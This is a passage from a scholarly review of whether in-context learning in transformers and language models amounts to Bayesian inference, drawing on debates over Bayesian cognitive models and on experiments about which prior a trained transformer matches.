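where c is a free parameter. After ten objects, this probability is 0.09 if c is 0.5 and 0.47 if c is 0.1. One setting produces a few large categories and the other produces many small ones.

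Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had mistaken the purpose of the models, which is to explain why people behave as they do. The models do this by identifying the problem people face and showing that their behaviour resembles a good solution. Aerodynamics explains bird flight in a similar way, without describing muscle or bone. Griffiths and colleagues also distinguished models of specific phenomena, which can be false, from frameworks such as the Bayesian approach or the germ theory of disease. Scientists can't refute a framework directly, and they keep it as long as it yields productive models.

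They answered that every kind of cognitive model involves free choices, and that Bayesian modellers at least have to declare theirs. Their example was word recognition, which gets easier roughly in line with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Builders of neural network models include the logarithm because it fits the data. Dennis Norris's "Bayesian reader" instead explains the effect by treating a word's frequency as its prior probability.

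Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, took up the same example. Norris had allowed that the prior could include other factors, such as the age at which people learn a word, if the data required it. So the prior was not a central commitment of the theory, while the claim that readers are near-optimal stayed constant between versions. Bowers and Davis accepted that a framework should be judged by how productive it is, and said they had never claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others. But they doubted that a good fit establishes the "why", because a different prior and likelihood might fit equally well and imply a different explanation.

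Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, resolved part of this by distinguishing vague theories, which make no definite predictions, from flexible ones, whose predictions are definite but vary with their parameter values. Anderson's model is flexible, but it could still lose to rival models of categorisation, and researchers who compared them found that some of the rivals did better. Hahn also pointed out that some Bayesian studies have no free parameters at all. In the 1960s, for example, psychologists drew coloured poker chips from bags of varying composition and compared people's changing judgments with the posterior. The experimenters had filled the bags, so they had nothing to adjust afterwards.

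Griffiths and colleagues seem right that a framework need not be falsifiable. But this defence also means that evidence for particular models doesn't automatically support applying the framework elsewhere. If "in-context learning is Bayesian inference" is a framework, it can guide research on GPT-3, but nobody can cite it as a discovery about GPT-3.

### Choosing the task and the decision rule

In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) argued that these models can appear successful because researchers select tasks that suit them. In one study, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall, and a model that combined Newtonian physics with noisy perception matched their judgments closely. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same physics. It predicted that people would nearly always be right, but children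 and many untutored adults make systematic errors, such as counting the weights while ignoring their distance from the pivot.

Research on transformers is open to a similar bias. Experimenters favour coins, dice and simple Markov chains because they can calculate the posterior predictive for these tasks, which may also be the tasks where a network can most easily approximate it.

Marcus and Davis also objected to how models were selected, and one of their examples concerns how people work out what a speaker means. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman showed participants a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and asked which one a speaker meant by "blue". Their model assumes that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. Using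 a prior measured in a separate experiment, the model assigns $57 of a $100 bet to the blue circle and $43 to the blue square, and predictions of this kind fitted the participants' answers almost perfectly.

The usual rule in decision theory is to take the best option every time. A speaker who follows this rule would never say "blue" to mean the blue circle, so a hearer should put all $100 on the blue square. Both versions of the model use Bayes' rule and the same prior over objects. They favour different objects only because they make different assumptions about how people turn probabilities into choices.

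Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, replied that their models of communication had used the same choice rule throughout. Marcus and Davis conceded this in *Still searching for principles*, but noted that Bayesian models in other domains use different rules, such as choosing the most probable hypothesis, taking the median of the posterior or drawing from it at random. Two studies of how people predict a bouncing ball used different rules, one of them with four parameters tuned to the data. The set of hypotheses raised the same problem. A study of infants and squeaky toys assumed that the infants chose between four hypotheses, but Marcus and Davis counted 43 that were about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 possible Bayesian models.

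The reply is a good defence of one line of work. If researchers keep a rule fixed from one study to the next, the rule can fail in the new study, so its success there is informative. But Marcus and Davis had criticised many lines of work, and the reply does not defend the others.

### Probability matching

To test a Bayesian model of learning, researchers must connect the posterior it produces to what the experiment measures, which is usually a choice. Eberhardt and Danks argued in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* that the usual way of making this connection undermines the claim that people are rational.

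Suppose the model's posterior gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and participants want only to be right. Each should choose the third hypothesis. But researchers typically count the model as confirmed if 30% of participants choose the first, 30% the second and 40% the third. Eberhardt and Danks's main example is a study in which children heard stories about a deer with itchy spots and then picked the cause. The researchers compared the share of children who picked each cause with the posterior probability that the model assigned to that cause for a single child.

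Choosing options in proportion to their probability is called probability matching, and it is less accurate than always choosing the most probable option. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always bets on heads wins 70% of the bets, while someone who bets on heads 70% of the time wins only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The standard argument for Bayesian updating is that anyone who plans to update differently will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. This argument assumes that people choose the option with the highest expected value. Probability matchers don't, so the argument gives no reason to call them rational.

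Eberhardt and Danks conclude that four claims can't all be true: people update as Bayesians, they maximise expected utility, experiments control their priors and utilities, and the spread of answers matches the model's posterior. They considered several ways to resolve the conflict. Matching the posterior can be optimal when people compete for a limited resource, but one person knowing the right answer doesn't stop others from knowing it. Alternatively, each participant might maximise expected utility, and small differences between participants might produce the spread. They thought this more promising, though nobody had tested it and the best-known version predicts a spread with the same peaks as the posterior but not the same proportions.

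Griffiths and colleagues offered another solution in their reply to Bowers and Davis. People may approximate the posterior by drawing samples from it, and a single sample can be enough when sampling takes a lot of effort and a mistake does little harm. With the 70% coin, drawing one sample per bet produces probability matching and wins 58% of the time. Taking the majority of three samples wins about 61% of the time, only three percentage points more, so matching is reasonable for someone with limited time. The sampling account also adds an adjustable quantity, the number of samples, which researchers would have to constrain by varying the stakes.

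The problem largely disappears for language models. Researchers can read a model's probabilities directly instead of inferring them from choices, and log loss is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities. The problem returns when researchers score only the model's top answer, as Xie and colleagues did on GINC, because very different forecasts can have the same top answer.

### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

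The debate later stalled, partly because people kept confusing the computational level with the algorithmic one. *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026) proposed testing the narrower claim that the mind's algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule. The priors and assumed rewards can be wrong, as long as applying the rule is one of the steps. For a given task, researchers would fit models with and without this step and see which kind fits best. If the two kinds make identical predictions, the test is inconclusive until someone finds a condition in which their predictions differ.

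In their suggested experiment, people judge the tilt of a striped patch under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. The task is simple enough that only a few models of it are sensible, and the 64 combinations of conditions should be enough to distinguish them.

The best evidence so far concerns how confident people are in such judgments. One kind of model calculates the posterior probability that the judgment is correct. Another bases confidence on the strength of the sensory evidence and never uses Bayes' rule. Several comparisons, some by Xue, Rahnev and a colleague, favour the second kind. Xue and Rahnev call the findings preliminary, and the result of such a comparison depends on which models the researchers included.

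By their criterion, some models based on amortized inference are not explicitly Bayesian, even though their designers intended them as Bayesian at the computational level. This matters for transformers because some proponents describe in-context learning as amortized Bayesian inference. Those proponents can accept that a transformer never applies Bayes' rule, so showing this would count only against people who make the stronger claim about steps. The network that counts flips and looks up its forecast in a table clearly fails the criterion. The small network of Mohammadpour and Franke, which combines evidence and then rescales it into an approximate posterior, is harder to classify.

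Xue and Rahnev have found a falsifiable claim, but most Bayesian modellers care about a different one, which concerns outputs and still needs its own test. Xue and Rahnev acknowledge that repeated failures of the first claim would change how people interpret computational-level models without refuting them.

### People, small transformers and language models

How far the psychologists' objections apply to in-context learning depends on whether the model learned from synthetic data or from web text.

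| | People | Transformer trained on synthetic data | Language model trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Estimated, assumed or tuned to fit | Set by the experimenter through the training data | Unknown, so estimated, assumed or tuned to fit |
| Objective | Disputed | Log loss | Log loss in pretraining, often other objectives later |
| Response | Usually a choice or a rating | A probability for every token | A probability for every token, if the developer gives access |
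| Internals | Hard to alter precisely | Open to any change | Open to change if the weights are public, but far larger |
| Training again with a different prior | Impossible | Cheap | Usually too expensive |

Like the psychologists who filled their own bags with poker chips, an experimenter who trains a transformer on coin flips knows how the data were generated. The experimenter also controls everything the transformer has seen, while the psychologists had to hope that participants believed what they were told about the bags.

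This makes it possible to recognise a failure. For example, Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformers predicted about as well as a Bayesian who ignores the hidden pairs. Feder and Urbanke had built the pairs into the training data, so they could tell that the networks had fallen short of the right posterior predictive. If the subjects had been people, a modeller could have proposed that they see the labels as unstructured, and reported a good Bayesian fit.

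They could also vary only the prior, as they did when they trained one network on two coins and another on coins of every bias. The equivalent experiment on people would need two groups of children who grew up in worlds with different coins. Researchers can also directly change a small network's internals, as Yan and colleagues did when they replaced the weights on its task vectors.

A close match between a person and a Bayesian model would be surprising, because nobody knows that the brain minimises log loss. Transformers are known to be trained to minimise it, and the log-loss identity already leads us to expect a close match from a well-trained one. With synthetic data, the objection that the prior is adjustable mostly fails, but the objection that the result was guaranteed is at its strongest.

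For few-shot prompts to a model trained on web text, the position is roughly reversed. Low average loss guarantees little about such prompts, but the prior is as free as anything in psychology. Gupta and colleagues, for example, attributed the errors of language models on biased coins mainly to miscalibrated priors. This could well be right. It is also the kind of explanation that Bowers and Davis distrusted, and it is convincing only if researchers estimate the prior separately and then hold it fixed. (The general problem of fitting an explanation to known results comes up again with few-shot experiments.)

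Even with access to the training data, researchers would still have to make assumptions that affect the result, as another case from Marcus and Davis shows. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict a film's total earnings from the fact that it had taken $10 million so far. They took their prior from real box-office records, but they also had to assume how such a question arises. They treated it as equally likely to be asked at any point in a film's earnings. But big films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone could have heard that it had taken $10 million. A more realistic assumption lowers the correct predictions and makes people's answers look too high. Similarly, someone with a complete copy of a model's training text would still have to decide how to divide it into latent tasks and how a few-shot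 prompt could arise from one of them.

A more recent exchange connects the two debates directly. Marcel Binz and colleagues proposed studying human cognition with meta-learned models, which are networks that get better at learning new tasks by training on many related ones. A simple example is a transformer trained on sequences of flips from many different coins. Binz and colleagues argued that such networks can learn the same posterior predictive as a Bayesian model, even for tasks where nobody can write down or evaluate the likelihood.

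Székely and Orbán (2024), in *Bayes beyond the predictive distribution*, objected that the equivalence depends on the prior, which is hidden in the network. The prior has most influence when data are scarce, and it is then hard to show that the network and the Bayesian model are equivalent. With abundant data, many priors lead to nearly the same forecast. Székely and Orbán also argued that comparing predictions alone misses a benefit of Bayesian modelling, since a modeller who writes down a prior and a likelihood states hypotheses that others can test against alternatives.

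Pólya's urn shows how the effect of a prior shrinks as data accumulate. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour gives the same forecasts as a uniform prior, and one that starts with ten of each gives the same forecasts as a prior concentrated around fair coins. After three heads and a tail, the two forecasts of heads are 0.667 and 0.542. After 300 heads and 100 tails, they are 0.749 and 0.738. A network that forecasts 0.74 after 400 flips could have either prior, or many others. Few-shot prompts contain only a handful of examples, so they are much closer to the four-flip case. A match between a language model and a Bayesian forecaster after hundreds of examples is therefore weak evidence that they would also match after four.

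## Which prior a trained transformer is Bayesian with respect to

Experimenters who generate their own training data seem to know the prior, because they chose it. But their choice still leaves several candidates. Suppose an experimenter picks eight biases at random between 0 and 1, and trains a transformer on flips of eight coins with those biases. At least five things could count as the model's prior:

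| Candidate | In the coin example |
|---|---|
| The distribution that the training tasks came from | Every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely |
| The tasks in the training data | A probability of 1/8 for each of the eight coins |
| The preference of the architecture and training for some predictors | Whatever favours, say, a simple counting rule over a stored list of eight biases |
| A prior fitted to the finished model | Whichever prior best reproduces the model's forecasts |
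| What remains after further training | The model's forecasts, as altered by rewards for certain answers |

The uniform distribution and the list of eight coins are both priors over tasks. These two priors would coincide if the supply of coins were unlimited, and much of the dispute about whether transformers are Bayesian comes from experiments in which the two priors differ. A preference built into training is a prior over ways of predicting, while a reward acts on the model's answers.

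### Seen tasks and the distribution behind them

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression to distinguish between two candidate priors. Each task is a list of eight weights. Each example in the prompt has eight random inputs and a target, the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance 0.25. The model predicts each of 16 targets from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers drew M lists of weights from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. The researchers varied M up to about a million.

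They trained on squared error instead of log loss. The best prediction under squared error is the posterior mean, so there is still a Bayesian optimum to compare with. If only the M seen tasks are possible, the best estimate of the weights averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{seen}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \, \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)}$$

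If any weights are possible, with the standard normal distribution as the prior, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The seen-task predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose the seen tasks have weights of 1 and −1, and the prompt comes from a new task with a weight of 0.5. After one example with an input of 1 and a target of 0.5, the seen-task predictor estimates the weight as 0.96 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.4. After a hundred such examples, the seen-task predictor has become more certain of the wrong weight, with an estimate of 1.00, while ridge regression estimates 0.499.

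With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the seen-task predictor, doing well on seen tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression, and they predicted new tasks much better than the seen-task predictor but had a higher training loss.

Raventós and colleagues then quadrupled the amount of training data without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra repetition pushed the model towards memorising its tasks, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it moved the model closer to ridge regression. Too little exposure to each task does not explain this, since with 32,768 tasks even the smaller dataset covered each one about 3,900 times.

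The title calls this in-context learning "non-Bayesian" because, on a strict reading of the Bayesian account, the model should minimise its pretraining loss, and the predictor that does so has the seen tasks as its prior. Above the threshold, the transformers instead matched ridge regression, which is also exactly Bayesian, but with the distribution the tasks were drawn from as its prior. Rival accounts predict ridge regression too, so the match doesn't favour the Bayesian account over them. The paper's text is more careful than its title, describing the models as non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution".

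When the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the models above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution. So they had learned the distribution's shape from a finite sample of tasks, rather than using ridge regression regardless of the data.

The regression result is a problem for both the triviality argument and the strict reading of the Bayesian account. The pretraining mixture was known and the training was extensive, but the model settled near a predictor with a higher loss than the posterior predictive.

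The simplest explanation, that the network could not distinguish so many tasks and blurred them together, does not seem to account for the results. The researchers modelled this blurring by replacing each seen task in the prior with a Gaussian cloud, but the transformers did better even than the version whose cloud width worked best on new tasks. Undertraining also seems an unlikely explanation, because training a smaller network for four times as long did not move its threshold. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the threshold, while making the small network wider or deeper raised it. These effects suggest that the training process itself favours some predictors over others, which is the third candidate in the table.

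### Mixtures of function families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, gave transformers prompts that left open both the family of functions and the particular function. In one experiment the tasks were regressions with ten weights. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the rest were random. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the posterior mean for the mixture of the two families. The researchers also solved for the weights implied by the transformer's predictions on fresh inputs, and these matched the posterior mean too. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* reports a similar result for a mixture of one linear and two nonlinear families, where identifying the family took more examples when the data were noisier.

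Another experiment used sums of waves to test whether transformers prefer simple functions. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the model showed no preference for low ones. When low frequencies were more common, its predictions favoured them after two examples and matched the right frequencies after more. Training with more high frequencies produced a preference for high ones. Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers add no inductive bias of their own. That seems too strong, because training drew new functions throughout. This made the tasks seen in training effectively the same as the distribution they came from, so the experiment could not reveal a preference between the two.

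Such a preference did appear when they limited the number of families. Each family combined ten of the 55 possible squares and products of the inputs, which allows about 29 billion families, and the researchers trained on between 10 and 5,000 of them. With few families, the transformer did badly on new ones. As the number grew, it got better at new families and worse at seen ones, until there was no difference. It then behaved much like a transformer trained on the full range of families. (The exact Bayesian predictor was too expensive to compute, so this second transformer stood in for it.)

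They also repeated the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues and followed the models through training. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the models first matched ridge regression on new tasks, then got worse at them and ended up between the two predictors. The same network trained on the same data can therefore be close to one prior midway through training and closer to another at the end, so any claim about which prior it matches has to specify the point in training.

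### A second inference during training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these shifts by applying Bayes' rule at two levels. They call the seen-task predictor "memorizing" and the predictor for the underlying distribution "generalizing". Within a prompt, each predictor infers the task. During training, a second inference weighs the two predictors against each other. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

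$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here ΔL is the amount by which the memorizing predictor's loss on the training data is lower. The last term is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors. The model's forecast should then be a weighted average of the memorizing forecast M and the generalizing forecast G:

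$$\text{forecast} = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it. This can't be computed in general, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the size of the smallest file they could get. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks, D. Early in training, the complexity term dominates, which favors the generalizing predictor. The loss term grows with N and can eventually outweigh the complexity term, which then favors the memorizing predictor. This switch happens later when there are more tasks.

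Of the three free parameters, α slows the accumulation of evidence, β scales the penalty for complexity, and γ sets the weight of the loss. The researchers trained transformers on regression, classification and draws from urns, and compared these models with the equation on 72 grids of training lengths and task counts. They fitted the parameters on 80% of the conditions and held out the rest. The average fit was an R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and 92% agreement for classification.

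The equation predicted results that it had not been fitted to, which is some evidence that this is a discovery about transformers and not just a way to keep calling them "Bayesian" after a bad result. For example, it implies that the time until memorizing takes over should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The observed times broadly followed this, apart from the last two.

Raventós and colleagues had reported that above the threshold, a model only gets closer to ridge regression as it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues disagreed, finding that such models approach both predictors but approach the memorizing one faster. If that continues, these models would eventually cross over to the memorizing predictor too, and the threshold would only mark where the crossover takes longer than anyone has trained. This is an extrapolation, and their largest experiments had 4,096 tasks.

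Other features look more like attempts to rescue the theory. The equation doesn't apply early in training, and the researchers set the cutoff by hand. In three classification conditions, the complexity measure failed to capture a clear preference for memorizing, so they multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. Models trained at a constant learning rate levelled off before they had fully memorized, which is inconsistent with the equation. The held-out conditions came from the same grids as the fitted ones, so success there mostly shows that the equation interpolates well.

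The second inference also departs from Bayes' rule. An ordinary Bayesian learner's log odds would grow in proportion to the number of training sequences, N, but here they grow as N^(1 − α). Without α, the predicted memorization came much too early.

The other departure is that the weights on the two predictors stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. Suppose the memorizing predictor considers only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, while the generalizing predictor treats all biases as equally likely. Suppose also that each has a weight of one half after training. After ten heads in a row, they forecast heads with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.92, so the equation gives 0.79. A full Bayesian would forecast 0.89, after shifting weight to the generalizing predictor because it gave ten heads about ten times the probability that the memorizing predictor did. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only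 sequences from seen tasks, so they have not tested prompts from new tasks, where the fixed-weight and full Bayesian forecasts would differ most.

The trade-off between loss and complexity looks like a real discovery about training. It is weaker evidence that in-context learning is Bayesian, because the fitted exponents absorb much of the departure from Bayes' rule. Wurgaft and colleagues say the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and the assumptions they give include a preference for simplicity and an inefficient use of data.

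### Reading a prior off a model

Nobody can list the tasks that a language model has seen, so some researchers try to infer its prior from its behaviour. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, borrowed a method from psychology. To find a model's prior over the bias of a coin, for example, an experimenter would choose a starting bias, simulate ten flips, show the model the result and ask it to estimate the bias. The experimenter would then simulate ten flips with the estimated bias, and repeat. If each estimate is a random draw from the model's posterior, the estimates eventually follow the model's prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains for each experiment on GPT-4.

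The method assumes that in-context learning is Bayesian, so its results can't be evidence for that assumption. The method also depends on how the model turns a posterior into an answer. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that choose the answer at random from models that choose it deterministically.

The prior inferred from the chain can depend heavily on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose a model has a uniform prior over a coin's bias. If it answers with random draws from its posterior, the chain recovers the uniform prior, which has a standard deviation of 0.29. If it always answers with the posterior mean, the estimates cluster around 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If it always answers with the most probable bias, which is the observed frequency, the chain eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. Someone who assumed random draws in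 all three cases would report three different priors for the same model.

*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to check whether the prior a language model gives when asked is the one it uses on examples in a prompt. The method fits parameters to the model's in-context predictions and compares the resulting distribution with the stated prior. It has to assume a type of function, such as a linear one, and fails if the model is using another type.

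Predictive Monte Carlo recovers a transformer's prior from the sequences it generates, without using stated estimates. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) had a trained transformer generate a long run of coin flips from an empty prompt and recorded the frequency of heads. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the model's prior, by the same reasoning from de Finetti's theorem that Ye and Namkoong used. Starting each run from a prompt of observed flips gives a sample from the posterior instead. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, the recovered prior was close to uniform, and the recovered posterior after 5 heads in 32 flips was close to the correct one.

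Long runs can reveal differences between priors that are not visible in short prompts. The forecaster who knows two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, gives the same forecasts for the first three flips as a Pólya urn that starts with four balls of each colour, whatever the results. After three heads, the probability of another head is 0.630 for the forecaster and 0.636 for the urn. But if each generates many runs of a thousand flips, the frequencies of heads from the forecaster will cluster near 1/3 and 2/3, while those from the urn will mostly spread out around 1/2.

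Using this method, Aswadi and colleagues again found that the prior shifts from the tasks seen in training to the underlying task distribution as the number of training tasks grows. But for a transformer trained on eight regression tasks, the posterior recovered from a prompt with a new task matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing one. Either the model departs from both, or the method is invalid in that case. The method requires the sequences the model generates to be exchangeable, at least in the long run, and nobody has verified this for trained transformers. It is also unknown whether the method works on language models.

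### Prior and likelihood

Even complete knowledge of a model's outputs would not settle its prior, because outputs don't split uniquely into a prior and a likelihood. Suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior over biases but gives each flip only half its proper weight as evidence. After k heads in n flips, her forecast of heads is

$$\frac{k/2 + 1}{n/2 + 2} = \frac{k+2}{n+4}$$

The right-hand side is also the forecast of someone who gives every flip its full weight but starts with a prior that favours fair coins, like an urn with two balls of each colour. The two forecasters agree after every sequence of flips, so predictive Monte Carlo would return the same prior for both, the one that favours fair coins.

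Regression has a similar ambiguity. Ridge regression's predictions depend only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance of the weights, so noise of 0.25 with a prior variance of 1 gives the same predictions as noise of 1 with a prior variance of 4. This ambiguity matters for claims such as Gupta and colleagues' diagnosis of miscalibrated priors, because a model that learns too slowly from coin flips could have too strong a prior or could be underweighting the evidence. The same predictions may also be consistent with different sets of tasks.

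In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, the prompt contains several complete datasets before the one of interest. These datasets show how tasks vary, so they act as a prior. To help identify which prior a transformer uses, an experimenter could change these datasets without retraining, keep the target task's examples fixed, and check whether the forecasts change as Bayes' rule requires. This test requires a transformer trained on prompts of that form.

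The exact prior sometimes matters little. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh et al., 2026) studies how to estimate many hidden rates, each from a single count, when the distribution of the rates is unknown. It proves that a Bayesian predictor with a fixed and fairly simple training prior does almost as well as one that knows the true distribution, whatever it is, and that the shortfall shrinks nearly in inverse proportion to the number of counts. The training prior has to put enough probability near every possible distribution. A prior on a finite list of regression tasks fails the equivalent condition because it gives no probability to tasks outside the list. The guarantee is also weak for short prompts.

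### After post-training

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with good responses. This still uses log loss, so the log-loss identity applies to the distribution of tuning examples instead of pretraining text. How much of the pretraining prior remains depends on how much tuning changes the model.

Reinforcement learning changes the objective. In a common form, the model maximises its average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplied by a constant β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* derives the best possible policy for a prompt x and a response y with reward r:

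$$P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; e^{\,r/\beta}\; P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. So the model from before reinforcement learning is one candidate for the prior afterward. But this is a prior over responses to a given prompt, not over latent tasks, and a reward is not the probability of any evidence.

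Suppose the reference model has learned the two coins perfectly. After heads, heads, tails, heads, it gives heads a probability of 0.6. Developers then reward it with one point for predicting the next flip correctly, so "heads" earns 0.6 points on average and "tails" earns 0.4. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 by e², and the model answers "heads" with probability 0.92. No posterior over the two coins can give a forecast above 2/3, so the model's answers no longer match the posterior predictive of its pretraining mixture, even though the formula started from it.

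Someone who knew the rewards and β could reverse the calculation and recover 0.6. But the training algorithms only approximate the formula, and outsiders seldom have the reward model. Zhu and Griffiths elicited priors from GPT-4 after it had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so those priors could reflect its pretraining text, the preferences of human raters, or both.

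## Whether real prompts have a latent task to infer

The coins, dice and regressions described so far have latent tasks because an experimenter defined them. Nobody defined tasks for web text, so the Bayesian account can apply to GPT-3 only if something else counts as the latent task. Tasks could be real features of how documents are produced, such as their author, genre or topic. They could also be useful fictions that theorists introduce to organise their predictions, or whatever the trained model represents as tasks.

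Theorists can prove many results without choosing between these. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, assume that each document starts with a random draw of an "underlying task or intent" from a prior they call "inaccessible". *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) assumes a finite set of tasks with a prior over them. Neither assumption provides a way to list the tasks in a given body of text, and the forecast for a prompt can depend on the list.

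### Three readings of the Curie prompt

Xie and colleagues describe the task in their prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie as getting from a name to a nationality. But the two examples also fit "country of birth" and "any adjective associated with the person". Curie was born in Warsaw and became a French citizen when she married, so these readings can give different answers. (Even "nationality" is unclear here, since Einstein was also Swiss and later American.)

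Suppose the three readings have equal priors. The first two give "German" and "Indian" with certainty, while the third gives each word a probability of 1/10, because many other adjectives suit Einstein and Gandhi.

| Reading | Probability of both examples | Posterior | Answer for Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality in adult life | 1 | 0.4975 | French |
| Country of birth | 1 | 0.4975 | Polish |
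| Any associated adjective | 1/100 | 0.0050 | Brilliant, Polish, pioneering and so on |

The examples count heavily against the broad reading, but they don't affect the odds between nationality and country of birth. More examples of people who stayed where they were born wouldn't either. "Handel was British" would help, since Handel was born in Germany, but some rival reading always remains. For instance, Einstein was born in 1879, Gandhi in 1869 and Curie in 1867, so the examples also fit "nationality for anyone born after 1868, and occupation for everyone else". A Bayesian can only avoid this reading by giving it a low prior. GPT-3's answer, "Polish", doesn't distinguish nationality from country of birth either, because many people would give that as Curie's nationality.

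The forecast also depends on how finely the modeller divides the tasks. Without the broad reading, the modeller could replace "country of birth" with two tasks, "country of birth" and "country where the person grew up". Both give "Polish" for Curie. If every task on the new list gets the same prior, the probability of "Polish" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the prompt is the same. If the two tasks instead split the prior of the one they replaced, the probability stays at 1/2.

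Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose labels could be read in two ways. In one case, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could mean sentiment or subject. On reviews where the two readings disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews, both models strongly favoured sentiment. On questions about pairs of texts, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version followed the meaning.

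These preferences could be hard to override. Averaged over many pairs of readings, the instruction-tuned model followed the less standard reading in 30.5% of test cases, and adding examples that fit only that reading raised the figure to 51.6%. A Bayesian who considered only the two readings and assumed that labels contain no errors would have switched completely after one such example. A Bayesian model with noisier tasks, or more of them, could explain the result, but we can't tell from the examples which explanation is right.

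### Merging and splitting tasks

Merging or splitting tasks can leave every prediction unchanged. Take any two tasks a and b in a mixture, and replace them with a single task m whose prior is π(m) = π(a) + π(b). Let m give each sequence x the probability

$$P(x \mid m) = \frac{\pi(a)\,P(x \mid a) + \pi(b)\,P(x \mid b)}{\pi(a) + \pi(b)}$$

Multiplying both sides by π(m) shows that m contributes as much to each sequence's total probability as a and b did together, so that total stays the same. Each next-token forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so the forecasts don't change either. The same equation gives the condition for splitting m into a and b.

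In the Curie example, merging nationality with country of birth gives one task, roughly "where the person is from", with a posterior of 0.995. Given the examples, this task gives "French" and "Polish" probability 1/2 each. The two original tasks each had a definite answer, so merging them moves most of the uncertainty from which task applies to what the answer is.

The five concepts in GINC have the same ambiguity, because a mixture of five hidden Markov models is also a single larger hidden Markov model whose hidden state includes which of the five is running. Under that description, a learner only tracks the hidden state and has no separate concept to infer. Counting five concepts requires limiting how many hidden states one concept may have.

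This matters for theorems about when a model can identify a task. The result of Xie and colleagues holds only as the number of examples grows without limit. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a finite number is enough, and that this number grows only polynomially as the required accuracy rises. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every task has at least some minimum prior probability, and that the prompt's task differs from every other by at least some minimum Kullback-Leibler divergence.

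Suppose someone splits the heads-heavy coin into a red coin and a blue coin with the same bias, each with half of the original prior. The divergence between them is zero, so the theorem no longer applies. But the split doesn't change the training data or any model trained on them. Merging indistinguishable tasks first would fix this case, but the modeller then needs a rule for when to stop merging. If only one task is left, the theorem implies little more than that a model can predict text like its training data.

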